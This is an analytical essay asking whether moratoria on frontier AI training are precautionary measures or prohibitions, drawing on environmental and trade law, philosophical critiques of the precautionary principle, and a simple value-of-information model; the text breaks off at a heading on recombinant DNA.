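# Moratoria on Frontier AI Training: Precautionary Measures or Prohibitions?

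## What the precautionary principle asks, and how it differs from caution, inertia and prohibition

A moratorium on frontier AI training suspends the computing work that produces the most capable AI models. Unlike a prohibition, it ends on a set date or when an achievable condition is met. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and some AI companies have proposed or carried out such suspensions, and the short ones are usually called pauses. Opponents often call moratoria bans, while supporters often defend them under the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental law under which a plausible threat of serious harm can justify protective action before scientists have established the harm.

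Opponents of moratoria are right that a moratorium, while it lasts, stops a developer from training just as a permanent prohibition would. If the two differ, the difference must lie in why the moratorium began and what would end it. Lawyers and regulators have argued about both questions for some fifty years, mostly over chemicals, food and pollution, and much of what they worked out is relevant to AI.

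### What a training run is

A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and feed it text and other data. After each batch of data, an algorithm changes the parameters slightly so that the network predicts the data a little better. The first and usually largest stage, pretraining, repeats this step over trillions of words. In later stages, engineers train the model on instructions and on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 10¹² parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens of data takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, or FLOP. That would take about 7,000 years on one chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 52 days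 on 50,000 such chips working together. Frontier runs, which produce models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, require computation on this scale.

Those numbers are a large part of why proposals for a halt aim at training rather than use. Few organisations can assemble fifty thousand chips, and those that can need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. A halt on training would therefore apply to few organisations, and lawmakers could define its limit as a compute threshold in FLOP, whereas a halt on use would have to reach many millions of people. Proposals also target training because a finished model is a set of files that someone can copy, steal or publish, and after that no authority can recall them. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, so anyone who wants to act before a dangerous capability exists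 has to act before the training run. During a halt, developers could still gain capability by improving the software around a model and giving it more computation per question.

### Three versions of the principle

EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, found no universally accepted definition of the precautionary principle and traced the idea to German law of the 1970s. *The Precautionary Principle*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), traces it to a 1969 Swedish statute that let the authorities restrict or ban an activity on the mere risk of an environmental hazard. Most versions since then include a threat of harm, uncertainty about it, and a response.

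The precautionary principle applies to uncertain dangers, so a case can fall outside it because there is too little evidence or too much. Millstone (2019), a critic of European practice, quotes the European Court of Justice as saying that protective measures may not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to risk". The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reserves precaution for plausible threats whose nature or scale experts cannot determine, and for known harms whose cause they cannot identify. Where regulators can quantify the risk and know what level of protection they want, it recommends ordinary prevention instead. Limits on car exhaust are a standard example of prevention, since the effects on air quality are known. The European Environment Agency considers the principle especially relevant where much more is unknown than known, as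 with emerging technologies. Frontier AI fits that description, but the principle cannot settle the disagreement over whether the evidence about its worst dangers has risen above conjecture.

Three texts show how far versions of the precautionary principle differ. The first is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective measures. The second came from a meeting of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues published it with a commentary in *The Precautionary Principle* (1998). UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, COMEST,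 wrote the third in 2005.

| Text | Harm | State of knowledge | Response | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | No full scientific certainty | Permits action: uncertainty is no excuse for delay | None assigned |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Requires precautionary measures | On the proponent of the activity |
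| COMEST, 2005 | "Morally unacceptable" harm | Scientifically plausible but uncertain | Requires action to avoid or diminish the harm | None assigned |

The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle is weaker than its reputation suggests. Principle 15 tells states to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", but the approach only rules out one argument for delay. Ellis and FitzGerald point out in *The Precautionary Principle in International Law* that a principle phrased in the negative requires no regulatory action. A government that decided the available measures against a threat were too expensive would not be in breach. The word "approach" also softened the text. IISD notes that some states avoid "principle" because it carries more legal weight.

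The Wingspread participants went further than Rio. They dropped the word "serious", wrote that measures "should be taken", and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. They also asked for an examination of all alternatives, "including no action", and wanted the principle to cover all human endeavours, which would include AI. Under the Wingspread rule, a developer would have to show that a training run was safe enough to begin. Under Rio, nobody would have to show anything, but a government could intervene without waiting for proof.

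UNESCO's COMEST version is harder to place. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) sorts formulations into weak, moderate and strong, and classes this one as moderate, meaning that possible grave damage is a reason for measures but does not demand them without restriction. Yet the COMEST text uses "shall", which is a command. I think the text is moderate less because of this command than because the harm must be morally unacceptable as well as plausible, and because a government may choose to diminish the harm rather than avoid it altogether. The paper takes up a proposal by the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur that a harm may be morally unacceptable because it falls on people who never agreed to the risk. Someone may have reasons to play Russian roulette alone, but no reason would justify playing it with the pistol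 at another person's head, however many chambers are empty.

### Caution

Much of the disagreement over moratoria comes from equating precaution with something else, most naturally caution. Caution is a disposition. A careful driver takes care in any weather, but the advice to drive carefully does not tell her when to stop. Precaution is more like a rule that a driver who cannot see whether the road ahead is clear because of fog must pull over until she can. The rule has a trigger, a measure and an end, and a passenger could check whether the driver had followed it.

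Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar argue that every sensible decision involves caution in a thin sense, because getting what one wants includes avoiding what one does not want. If the precautionary principle meant only that, nobody would need to demand it. The principle also ranks safety above gains, but only for risks that are extraordinary in some way. They concede to the critics that good decisions do not always follow this ranking. For example, we admire people who run into burning houses, even though they put the gain first.

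The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the European Union's guidance on the subject, assigns caution to scientists and the precautionary principle to decision-makers. A toxicologist setting an acceptable daily intake for a food additive exercises caution by applying a safety factor to results from animal studies, with a larger factor when the data are poorer. The principle applies when such adjustments fail because there is nothing sound to extrapolate from. The choice then passes to people who are accountable for the level of risk a society will bear. Advocates have not always kept to this distinction. Raffensperger's fact sheet for the Wingspread statement explains the principle with "Better safe than sorry" and similar adages, which describe caution instead.

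### Inertia

Inertia is leaving things as they are, and the Rio wording rules out the most respectable excuse for it, a lack of full scientific certainty. Raffensperger and colleagues use the example of smoking. Doctors strongly suspected that cigarettes caused lung cancer long before anyone had proved it scientifically. Many smokers quit because of that suspicion, but others kept smoking, and many of them had died by the time the proof was complete.

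The European Commission accepts that a decision not to act can be a proper response to an uncertain risk, so doing nothing is not always inertia. It is inertia when a government does nothing just because the evidence is uncertain, without weighing that evidence. A government that reads the research on frontier AI and concludes, with reasons, that training should continue has applied the precautionary principle as much as one that stops it.

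Inertia can also keep a restriction in place, which matters more for moratoria. Suppose a doctor suspects an allergy and takes a patient off milk until a test comes back, but nobody orders the test. Five years later the patient still drinks no milk, more out of habit than because of the suspicion. The original decision was precautionary, and the mistake was failing to follow it up. A restriction on training could go wrong in the same way if it started for a good reason but nobody was responsible for reviewing it.

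### Prohibition

A prohibition does not require uncertainty. Laws against drunk driving rest on a danger that nobody seriously disputes, and they are not provisional pending further study. Other prohibitions rest on moral objection, as when a family keeps meat off the table because its members think it wrong to kill animals. Ellis and FitzGerald point out that a consumer may believe hormone-treated beef is safe to eat and still object to it out of concern for animals or small family farms. More health data would not answer her objection. Similarly, someone may hold that nobody should ever build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks), however safe it turned out to be. That may be a good position, but it is not a precautionary one, and evidence of safety would give no reason to lift a moratorium that rested on it.

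Precaution differs from prohibition in the grounds for a measure and how the measure ends, not in severity. Precaution can lead to a ban. Some commentators whom Ellis and FitzGerald cite want to prohibit all chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in animals' fatty tissue, even without evidence that a particular one is toxic, because the chemicals resemble others that proved harmful. Their reasoning is precautionary, but it would lead to a ban on the whole class, with no way to exempt an individual chemical.

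More often the response is milder. *Prudent precaution* (2008), an advisory report by the Health Council of the Netherlands, rejects the idea that uncertain damage implies a ban and describes the principle as a strategy whose outcome "is not a foregone conclusion". The Wingspread group wanted the strong version, but even its model example was not a ban. Raffensperger and colleagues point to a 1989 Massachusetts law that requires manufacturers using any of some 900 industrial chemicals above set quantities to look for alternatives every two years, though they need not adopt any. They report that companies in the state cut toxic emissions by more than two-thirds and total use of toxic chemicals by 20% between 1990 and 1995. They offer no comparison with other states, so it is unclear how much of that the law achieved. Still, the law forbids no chemical, and its own advocates call it precautionary.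 These examples do not answer the charge that the principle, applied consistently, would paralyse every choice, because that charge concerns the principle's logic rather than its record.

### The conditions that law attaches

The European Commission's guidance of February 2000 gives the most detailed account of what makes a measure precautionary and not merely restrictive. The Commission spelled out the limits partly to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. It separates the decision whether to act from the decision how to act. The first is "an eminently political decision" about the level of risk a society finds acceptable, though it should follow a scientific evaluation as complete as the data allow. Officials should consider even a minority opinion among scientists, provided that the minority has a credible reputation. For the second decision, the Commission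 sets six conditions.

The first is proportionality. A measure must fit the level of protection the authorities have chosen and must not aim at zero risk, which hardly ever exists. Officials should look for less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well, such as tighter controls, reduced exposure or provisional limits. They should also count harms that appear slowly, because precaution often concerns damage that surfaces ten or twenty years later.

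The guidance says that a total ban may be a disproportionate response to a potential risk in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others. It also says that an incomplete risk assessment can leave officials with few options. Setting a safe dose requires knowing roughly how harm rises with dose, and without that knowledge there is no basis for choosing a limit between full permission and a ban. The less anyone understands about a hazard, the harder it is to show that something short of a ban would be enough. In the AI debate, supporters of a full halt can use this reasoning to defend one, while opponents can object that it means ignorance will always favour a halt.

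Two further conditions are non-discrimination and consistency. Non-discrimination means treating like cases alike unless there are objective grounds for a difference. A training halt that bound one company but not a rival with an equally capable model would fail this condition. Consistency means that a measure should resemble those already in force in comparable fields where the data are complete. A halt far harsher than the rules for comparable hazards in biology, for example, would at least need an explanation.

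The authorities must also examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. For the European Commission, these include non-economic costs. It follows the European courts in giving public health greater weight than economic considerations, but the costs of the measure still count. The OECD makes the same demand in technology policy. It argues that a decision not to deploy something can itself cause major long-term harms, and that regulators often face two risks at once with no obviously precautionary choice between them.

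The fifth condition is review. A measure should last as long as the scientific information remains incomplete or inconclusive and the risk remains too high to impose on society. Officials should revisit it as new findings come in. The Commission ties this review to the progress of knowledge rather than to a fixed date. On its view, a measure can be provisional without the expiry date that people often assume a temporary restriction needs, as long as research continues and someone reviews the results. The weakness of this approach is that a measure that lasts until the science is complete may never end.

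The last consideration is who must produce the evidence. European law already puts that burden on business for drugs, pesticides and food additives. It treats these products as dangerous until the company shows scientifically that they are not, and until then the authorities may not approve their use, "unless exceptionally for test purposes". For other products, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. A precautionary measure can move the burden to the producer, but the Commission, unlike the Wingspread group, insists that this be decided case by case rather than made a general rule.

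The guidance is not legislation, but a binding trade agreement contains similar requirements. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) governs national rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. Members must normally have adequate scientific evidence for such rules. Under Article 5.7, however, where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", a member "may provisionally adopt" measures "on the basis of available pertinent information", including information from international organisations and other members. The member must then seek the further information needed for "a more objective assessment of risk" and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

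The WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, read four requirements into this text in a dispute over Japanese rules on agricultural products. When a state adopts a measure, the scientific information must be insufficient, and the state must act on the pertinent information it has. For as long as it keeps the measure, the state must seek further information and review the measure within a reasonable period. The measure must meet all four requirements. The tribunal set no general length for the reasonable period, because it depends on how hard the missing information is to get and on the character of the measure. A later WTO panel tested individual European states' bans on genetically modified products against the same article.

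A state can also defend a measure as precautionary without relying on the article, as the European Union did throughout the dispute over hormone-treated beef. It began to ban imports of such beef in 1989 and argued before the WTO that some health hazards had come to light only long after people had assumed the products were safe. Ellis and FitzGerald record that it did not invoke Article 5.7, and the Appellate Body found against it under other provisions. The duties to investigate and to review therefore did not apply to the ban.

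### Six questions for any moratorium

None of these texts was written with AI in mind, and the SPS Agreement doesn't cover anything like it. The European Commission expected that other fields might need somewhat different principles. The texts are still an adequate source of tests, and six questions follow from them. The selection is an editorial judgment. No court or treaty uses this list, and someone else might have made the weighing of costs and benefits a separate question instead of including it in the last one.

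1. Trigger: what evidence, of what harm, set the measure off? The Commission wants an identified danger and a scientific evaluation, and the WTO text wants pertinent information. A halt that follows a specific finding in a test has a trigger. A halt that follows from general unease about AI has only caution behind it.

2. Scope: what may people not do, and which people? Equal treatment is one reason to ask. Another is that a halt on runs above a compute threshold leaves most AI research alone, whereas a halt on any research that might advance AI leaves very little.

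3. Exit condition: what finding, event or date ends the measure, and who decides that it has arrived? A date is easy to check but has no connection with the danger. A finding has the connection, but the parties may never agree that they have it.

4. Burden of proof: must developers show that a run is safe enough, or must those who want the halt show that it is dangerous? Either answer is compatible with precaution. How much evidence would be enough matters as much as who has to supply it, since nobody can prove the complete absence of risk.

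5. Search for evidence: is anyone obliged to do the missing research during the halt, and does anyone pay for it? Authorities do not always want to know. Millstone alleges that the Commission's own environment department quietly tried to avoid uncovering evidence that might lead to calls for tighter regulation. An authority attached to an existing ban could have the opposite motive and behave in the same way.

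6. Lesser measure: would something less restrictive give the same protection? For AI the candidates include independent testing before release, stronger security around a model's files, and permission to scale up in steps with a check at each. The last resembles the stepwise and experimental approach that the OECD recommends for hydrogen, in place of a yes or a no. Here too belongs the question of what the halt itself costs, for instance in medical research that arrives later.

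A moratorium can have a reasonable answer to each of these questions and still be a ban in effect, because the answers interact. Suppose developers carry the burden of proof, the moratorium ends only when they show that the next generation of models is safe, and its scope covers every experiment that could show this. Then nobody can meet the exit condition. Drug law avoids this problem by letting a company give an unapproved drug to a small number of volunteers under supervision and learn from the results. It is less clear what the equivalent trial would be for a frontier model. If researchers can learn what they need from smaller models and existing ones, they can still meet the exit condition during a halt on large training runs. But if the relevant dangers appear only at the new scale, the moratorium forbids the necessary test, and it is a prohibition unless it allows an exceptional run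 under special safeguards.

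## The objection that precaution amounts to prohibition

Critics give three main arguments that the precautionary principle ends in prohibition. The first is that nobody can show that an activity is harmless, so a duty to show it forbids every activity. The second is that a strict version of the principle rules out restrictions as well as the activities they restrict. The third is that, in practice, governments that adopt the principle block innovations they should have allowed. These arguments need separate answers. They are also hard to combine, because if the second is sound, the principle cannot favour prohibition any more than it favours anything else.

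### Proving that something is safe

Under the World Charter for Nature, a 1982 United Nations text, an activity should not proceed unless people fully understand its potential adverse effects. Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, objected that nobody ever fully understands the adverse effects of anything, so the clause, taken literally, means "Don't do anything." He made the same objection to requiring a company to prove in advance that it will cause no harm. If governments had enforced such a rule for the past century, they would have kept out electricity and most other technology, and perhaps much environmental regulation too.

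Cancer research shows how hard it is to meet this demand. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes a substance as probably not carcinogenic only on strong evidence that it does not cause cancer. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that only one substance had met that standard. Establishing that something does not happen takes a great deal of work, so a substance's failure to meet the standard does not mean that it is dangerous.

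Some advocates have asked for the kind of proof that Stone criticized. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a US Senate subcommittee that activities with an uncertain risk of significant damage should not go ahead until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. It also quotes a conference declaration on protecting European seas, under which "even a small amount of doubt" about safety would be enough to stop an activity with a serious worst case.

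The argument fails against more modest versions, though. In *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, an undergraduate response to Stone, MacLeod observes that moving the burden of proof settles who must provide the evidence but doesn't restrict anything by itself. How much evidence they must provide is a further choice, and MacLeod describes a range from modest proof of safety for a few activities to proof of utter safety for all of them. A driving test puts the burden of proof on the learner, yet most learners eventually pass because the examiner requires some competent driving, not proof that they will never crash.

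The law professor Richard Stewart, whose list Sunstein reproduces, distinguishes four versions of the precautionary principle. Under the weakest, uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation. Under the second, regulators set limits with a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available technology for activities that might do substantial harm, and the strictest prohibits those activities. Under both the third and the fourth, people are exempt if they show that their activity presents "no appreciable risk".

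The best-available-technology version would let an AI developer train a model of any size if it used the strongest known security and testing. Only the strictest version leads to a halt, and even that version gives developers a way to avoid one. Sunstein adds that one could write a precautionary principle for every regulatory tool, such as a duty to disclose risks or a financial incentive to reduce them.

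The argument from proof still applies to any moratorium that ends when developers have "proved safety" but sets no standard of proof. Its supporters may have a reasonable standard in mind, but an official applying it could always ask for more. Stating a standard does not always solve the problem, because some evidence cannot be obtained. Stone points out that the necessary experiment may be unethical or may not exist. For example, no test can show with confidence what would happen if greenhouse gases reached four times their pre-industrial level. Similarly, nobody can test an AI model that does not exist yet.

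### Risks on both sides

Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, calls the precautionary principle incoherent because every option carries risks, including precautionary steps. He had already worked out the reasoning in his 2003 article, which begins with a strong version of the principle, under which a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk needs only a little scientific plausibility.

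Applied to electricity, the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every choice, including doing nothing. A nuclear power station might have an accident, so the government must stop it. Without the station, the utility will burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the government must stop that as well. Going without the electricity would endanger people who depend on heating and hospitals, so the principle forbids that too.

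Sunstein's complaint is that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", so he does not think that precaution amounts to prohibition. An opponent of a training halt cannot easily combine this complaint with the argument from proof. If a halt would create risks, for instance by delaying medicines, then the strong principle forbids the halt rather than requiring it.

Sunstein attributes the principle's appeal to selective attention. People mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, tend to think of nature as benign, and worry about hazards that come easily to mind, with little regard to how probable those are. They also overlook the side effects of regulation. The principle gives a clear answer to someone who sees only one of the risks. Governments are selective too. When Sunstein wrote, Europe had been more precautionary than the United States about hormones in beef but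 less so about mad cow disease.

The same psychology can work against caution. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, suggests that opponents of AI regulation may give too much weight to visible profits and too little to distant, hypothetical dangers. It still finds the precautionary principle of little help with AI, because nobody can yet tell whether AI's harms would be worse than the loss of benefits such as faster vaccine development. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) starts from similar uncertainty and concludes that international law obliges states to regulate AI, because human extinction would be irreversible and its probability is not zero.

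The disagreement is about whether the harms of restricting an activity are comparable to the harms of allowing it. Sunstein's symmetry between them fails if a restriction would at worst delay some benefits while the activity could end in extinction. It holds if the restriction could also lead to catastrophe, for example by giving the lead to a less careful developer.

Regulators can act even when there are risks on both sides. Hansen and Tickner describe the case of nitrites, which manufacturers add to bacon and other cured meat to prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites react in the body to form carcinogens. A ban would have reduced the risk of cancer but increased the risk of botulism. Instead, the US Department of Agriculture in 1978 ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which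 blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the carcinogens. Officials could do this because chemists understood the reaction. Such a compromise is harder to find when nobody knows how the harm would come about.

Two philosophers have tried to state the precautionary principle so that it does not forbid everything. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) limits it to cases that meet John Rawls's conditions for when it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The people deciding must lack reliable information about probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the safest option guarantees. The options they reject must have possible outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

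Gardiner's conditions prevent the paralysis because a bare possibility of harm no longer triggers the principle, but they also limit when it applies. His principle would support a halt on training only if the halt's own worst outcome were acceptable, and someone who fears that a halt would let a reckless government get ahead will deny that. The condition about gains is just as contentious, since a ten-year delay to a new medicine may matter little to a healthy thirty-year-old but matters a great deal to a patient who needs it now. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects instead that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's single rule, and that nobody can rank those practices by strength.

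In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Daniel Steel keeps the principle broad but restricts how people use it. His consistency requirement is that the version of the principle that justifies a measure must not also rule that measure out. (The European Commission uses the same name for a different condition.) Steel's proportionality combines consistency with efficiency, which means that a government should prefer the less costly of the measures that pass the consistency test.

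Suppose someone argues for a training halt on the ground that a few credible experts expect catastrophe without one. If a few credible experts also expect catastrophe from the halt, the argument fails Steel's test. Its defender then needs a stricter standard of evidence, one that the danger from training meets and the danger from the halt does not. There may be no such standard, and then the principle supports neither side. Steel answers the charge of incoherence, but only by making the outcome depend on evidence that people in the AI debate dispute.

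Sunstein accepts a good deal of precaution. He calls the weak versions of the principle unobjectionable and important, and he finds the European Commission's guidance mostly sensible. He also suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm leads only to more research, somewhat stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to controls. His argument therefore succeeds against supporters of a halt who think a possible catastrophe settles the matter, but not against those who have weighed the halt's risks and found them smaller than the risks of continued training.

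### Innovation that never happens

The practical argument could be right even if the precautionary principle were coherent. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applied this argument to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They want governments to follow an "innovation principle" instead, letting new technologies go ahead and dealing with problems as they appear, because they think most new technologies do much more good than harm. Adam Thierer defends the same default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that people learn to live with new technology by trying it and that policies designed around worst-case scenarios also prevent the greatest benefits.

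The transhumanist philosopher Max More turned this attitude into a rival rule, the proactionary principle. He puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, and wants them to count the opportunities people would lose as well as the direct costs. He reasons that the most important inventions were neither obvious nor well understood when they were new. But he also wants measures to be proportionate to the probability and size of the impact, and the European Commission asks for something very similar. The main practical difference is that when evidence is missing, More's rule lets the activity continue, while the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle puts it on hold.

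*The Dangers of Precaution*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute polemic against European policy, cites the Greek myth in which the gods deny mankind fire, partly because it is dangerous, and so leave people with the greater dangers of a world without it. The article also claims that the risks of innovation are vastly smaller than those of stagnation. That may be true, but the article gives no supporting figures.

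In a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to count the cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary. The agency's earlier collection of case studies had covered only real hazards that governments had ignored. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none that were suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms, most of them from a handful of publications.

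A case counted as a false alarm only if the authorities had taken regulatory measures because they suspected a risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. The reviewers first looked for an assessment by an international scientific body, then for one by a national body. Where neither existed, they read the journal literature themselves.

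Only four of the 88 cases qualified. In about a third, the risk was real. Acid rain, for example, damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, including mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included scares that no government had acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, and cases in which critics had looked at only one of several dangers or had mistaken a trade-off, like the one over nitrites, for a false alarm.

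The four false alarms were all American. In 1971, the Department of Agriculture decided to have extra corn planted because it expected a blight to return, but the blight did not. In 1976, the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977, it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. The last case was the Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and makes food keep longer. Only the last resembles a prohibition, so even when precaution went wrong, it seldom took the form of a ban. Hansen and Tickner do not make this point against the critics.

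Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count supports only the narrower claim that the critics' own lists contain few clear examples. The 88 cases are a collection of complaints, not a sample of precautionary measures, so four in 88 doesn't tell us how often such measures prove unnecessary. The definition of a false alarm is also strict. It excludes restrictions whose justification remains unsettled after decades, although these may have cost a great deal in the meantime. Even where the risk was real, the response may have been disproportionate.

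For moratoria, the most important part of Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm is that it covers only formal regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the United States had a de facto moratorium on new nuclear power stations. Hansen and Tickner do not count it as a false alarm, mainly because critics had ignored the problems of waste and cost, but they add that it would not qualify anyway because it was only de facto. A voluntary pause by AI companies would fall outside their definition for the same reason, however costly or pointless it turned out to be. A review of this kind also cannot count the products that people never developed because they expected a refusal, so it does not address a large part of what worries Thierer and More.

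### When waiting pays

A halt has drawbacks, so whether it is worthwhile depends largely on what people learn while it lasts. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and, independently, Claude Henry (1974) showed that when a step is irreversible and better information is on its way, keeping the choice open has a value that a simple comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out. For example, an engineer can put off damming a valley until next year, but nobody can restore the valley once it has been flooded.

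Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) connected this idea with the precautionary principle. In their model, greater scientific uncertainty can justify stronger prevention today, but only under particular assumptions about people's attitudes to risk.

To apply the idea to training, suppose a new model brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 2,000 if it is not. A halt delays the gain, reducing it to 90, but with probability q it reveals whether the model would be safe. If it reveals nothing, the developer has to decide based on the original odds.

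If the chance of harm is 10%, proceeding at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110, which is worse than never proceeding, worth 0. A developer who halts and learns whether the model is safe will train it only if it is, gaining 90, and will otherwise lose nothing. The model has a 90% chance of being safe, so learning the truth is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. If the halt reveals nothing, proceeding still has a negative expected value, so the developer doesn't train the model. The halt is therefore worth 81q, where q is the probability that it reveals whether the model is safe.

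With a 2% chance of harm, proceeding at once is worth 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 58. A halt that reveals the truth is worth 0.98 × 90 = 88.2. If the halt reveals nothing, the developer proceeds anyway, and the halt is worth 88.2 − 40 = 48.2. If q is the probability that the halt reveals the truth, the halt is worth 48.2 + 40q overall, which exceeds 58 only if q is above about 0.25.

| Choice | Value at a 10% chance of harm | Value at a 2% chance of harm |
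|---|---|---|
| Proceed at once | −110 | 58 |
| Never proceed | 0 | 0 |
| Halt, then decide | 81q | 48.2 + 40q |

When q is zero, a halt has no advantage over a ban for the person who sees a 10% chance of harm, because nothing gives the developer a reason to start again. For the person who sees a 2% chance, the halt is better than a ban but is only a delay that loses 9.8 in value. When q is 0.5, the halt is worth 40.5 to the first person and 68.2 to the second, and both prefer it to either alternative. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree on a halt, as long as they expect to learn something from it.

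The value of q depends partly on whether the people who design the halt fund the missing research or forbid the experiments it needs. The example favors halts by assuming that the evidence never misleads and that the developer acts on it. It also omits less restrictive measures, such as a small supervised trial, which would be the better choice if it revealed as much as a halt with fewer drawbacks.

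A halt is less attractive if rivals keep going. Suppose they take enough of the market to cut the gain after a halt from 90 to 70. At a 2% chance of harm, the halt would then be worthwhile only if q, the chance that it reveals the truth, exceeded about 0.74. If the gain fell below about 59, even a halt that was certain to reveal the truth would not be worthwhile.

A dangerous model could hurt everyone, whoever trained it. If a rival is sure to train a model with a 10% chance of causing harm, the expected loss of 200 remains even if the first developer stops, and that developer also gives up an expected gain of 90. A halt by one company can still be worthwhile if its findings would persuade the others to stop, but otherwise the calculation favours an agreement that binds all of them.

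The case for waiting does not always support a restriction. Before the swine flu vaccination, one member of the government's advisory committee suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until clearer signs of an epidemic appeared. According to some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. Here the precaution was vaccination, which was the irreversible step. The authorities vaccinated about 40 million people, and the programme caused some deaths.

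Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, applies a calculation of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people alive now, who will all eventually die if nothing changes and who might live much longer with superintelligence. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. On many of his assumptions, even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting, and the best course is often to move quickly until the capability is within reach and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

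A crude calculation, much simpler than Bostrom's models, gives a rough estimate of the harm of delay on this view. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. If superintelligence would save everyone then alive, and if only the number of lives counts, a year's delay saves as many lives in expectation as it loses when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. A productive first year of safety research might well achieve that, but a tenth year might not.

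So even this view, which is unusually favourable to haste, supports a short halt with a high q, though not a long one from which people would learn little. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept much longer delays, because extinction would deprive those generations of everything, while a delay would do them little harm.

### Form, effect and grounds

Whether a moratorium amounts to a ban depends on how one distinguishes the two. The simplest test is whether the text contains a date or a condition on which the measure ends. Anyone who reads the text can check this, but its drafters can write a condition that nobody will ever meet, either deliberately because they want a ban or by accident when they want a real moratorium.

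A second way to classify a measure is by its expected effect, so that it counts as a ban if it is unlikely ever to end, even if its text provides for an end. In the example, that would depend on q and on whether the authority would act on good news. Moratoria in other fields have sometimes outlasted their purpose, so this worry is reasonable. But classifying a measure this way requires a forecast, and people's forecasts depend on how hard they think the underlying problem is. A researcher who expects five years of work to show how to control a superintelligent system will call the measure a moratorium, while a colleague who thinks the problem is insoluble will call it a ban, even if both have read the text correctly.

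The third way to classify a measure is by its supporters' reasons. A measure is precautionary if they want it because of an uncertain danger and would lift it if the evidence removed that danger. Readers can't determine these reasons from the measure's text, and members of a coalition may have quite different ones. It helps to ask supporters in advance what finding would change their minds. Those who can describe one have given a precautionary reason, even if the finding is unlikely to come soon.

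These tests can give conflicting answers. Suppose a town closes its swimming pool until the roof has been repaired. The closure is temporary in form. If the council sets aside no money for the repair, the expected effect is permanent closure, even if the councillors sincerely fear that the roof will fall in. If they really want to sell the land, their grounds are not precautionary, even if a builder finishes the repair within a month.

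## Temporary halts in biology, nuclear power and whaling

Halts on two kinds of biological research each ended within four years, but California's halt on new nuclear plants and the international halt on commercial whaling have lasted for decades. All four began as temporary measures, so they can be cited both for and against the fear that a pause in AI training would never end.

### Recombinant DNA

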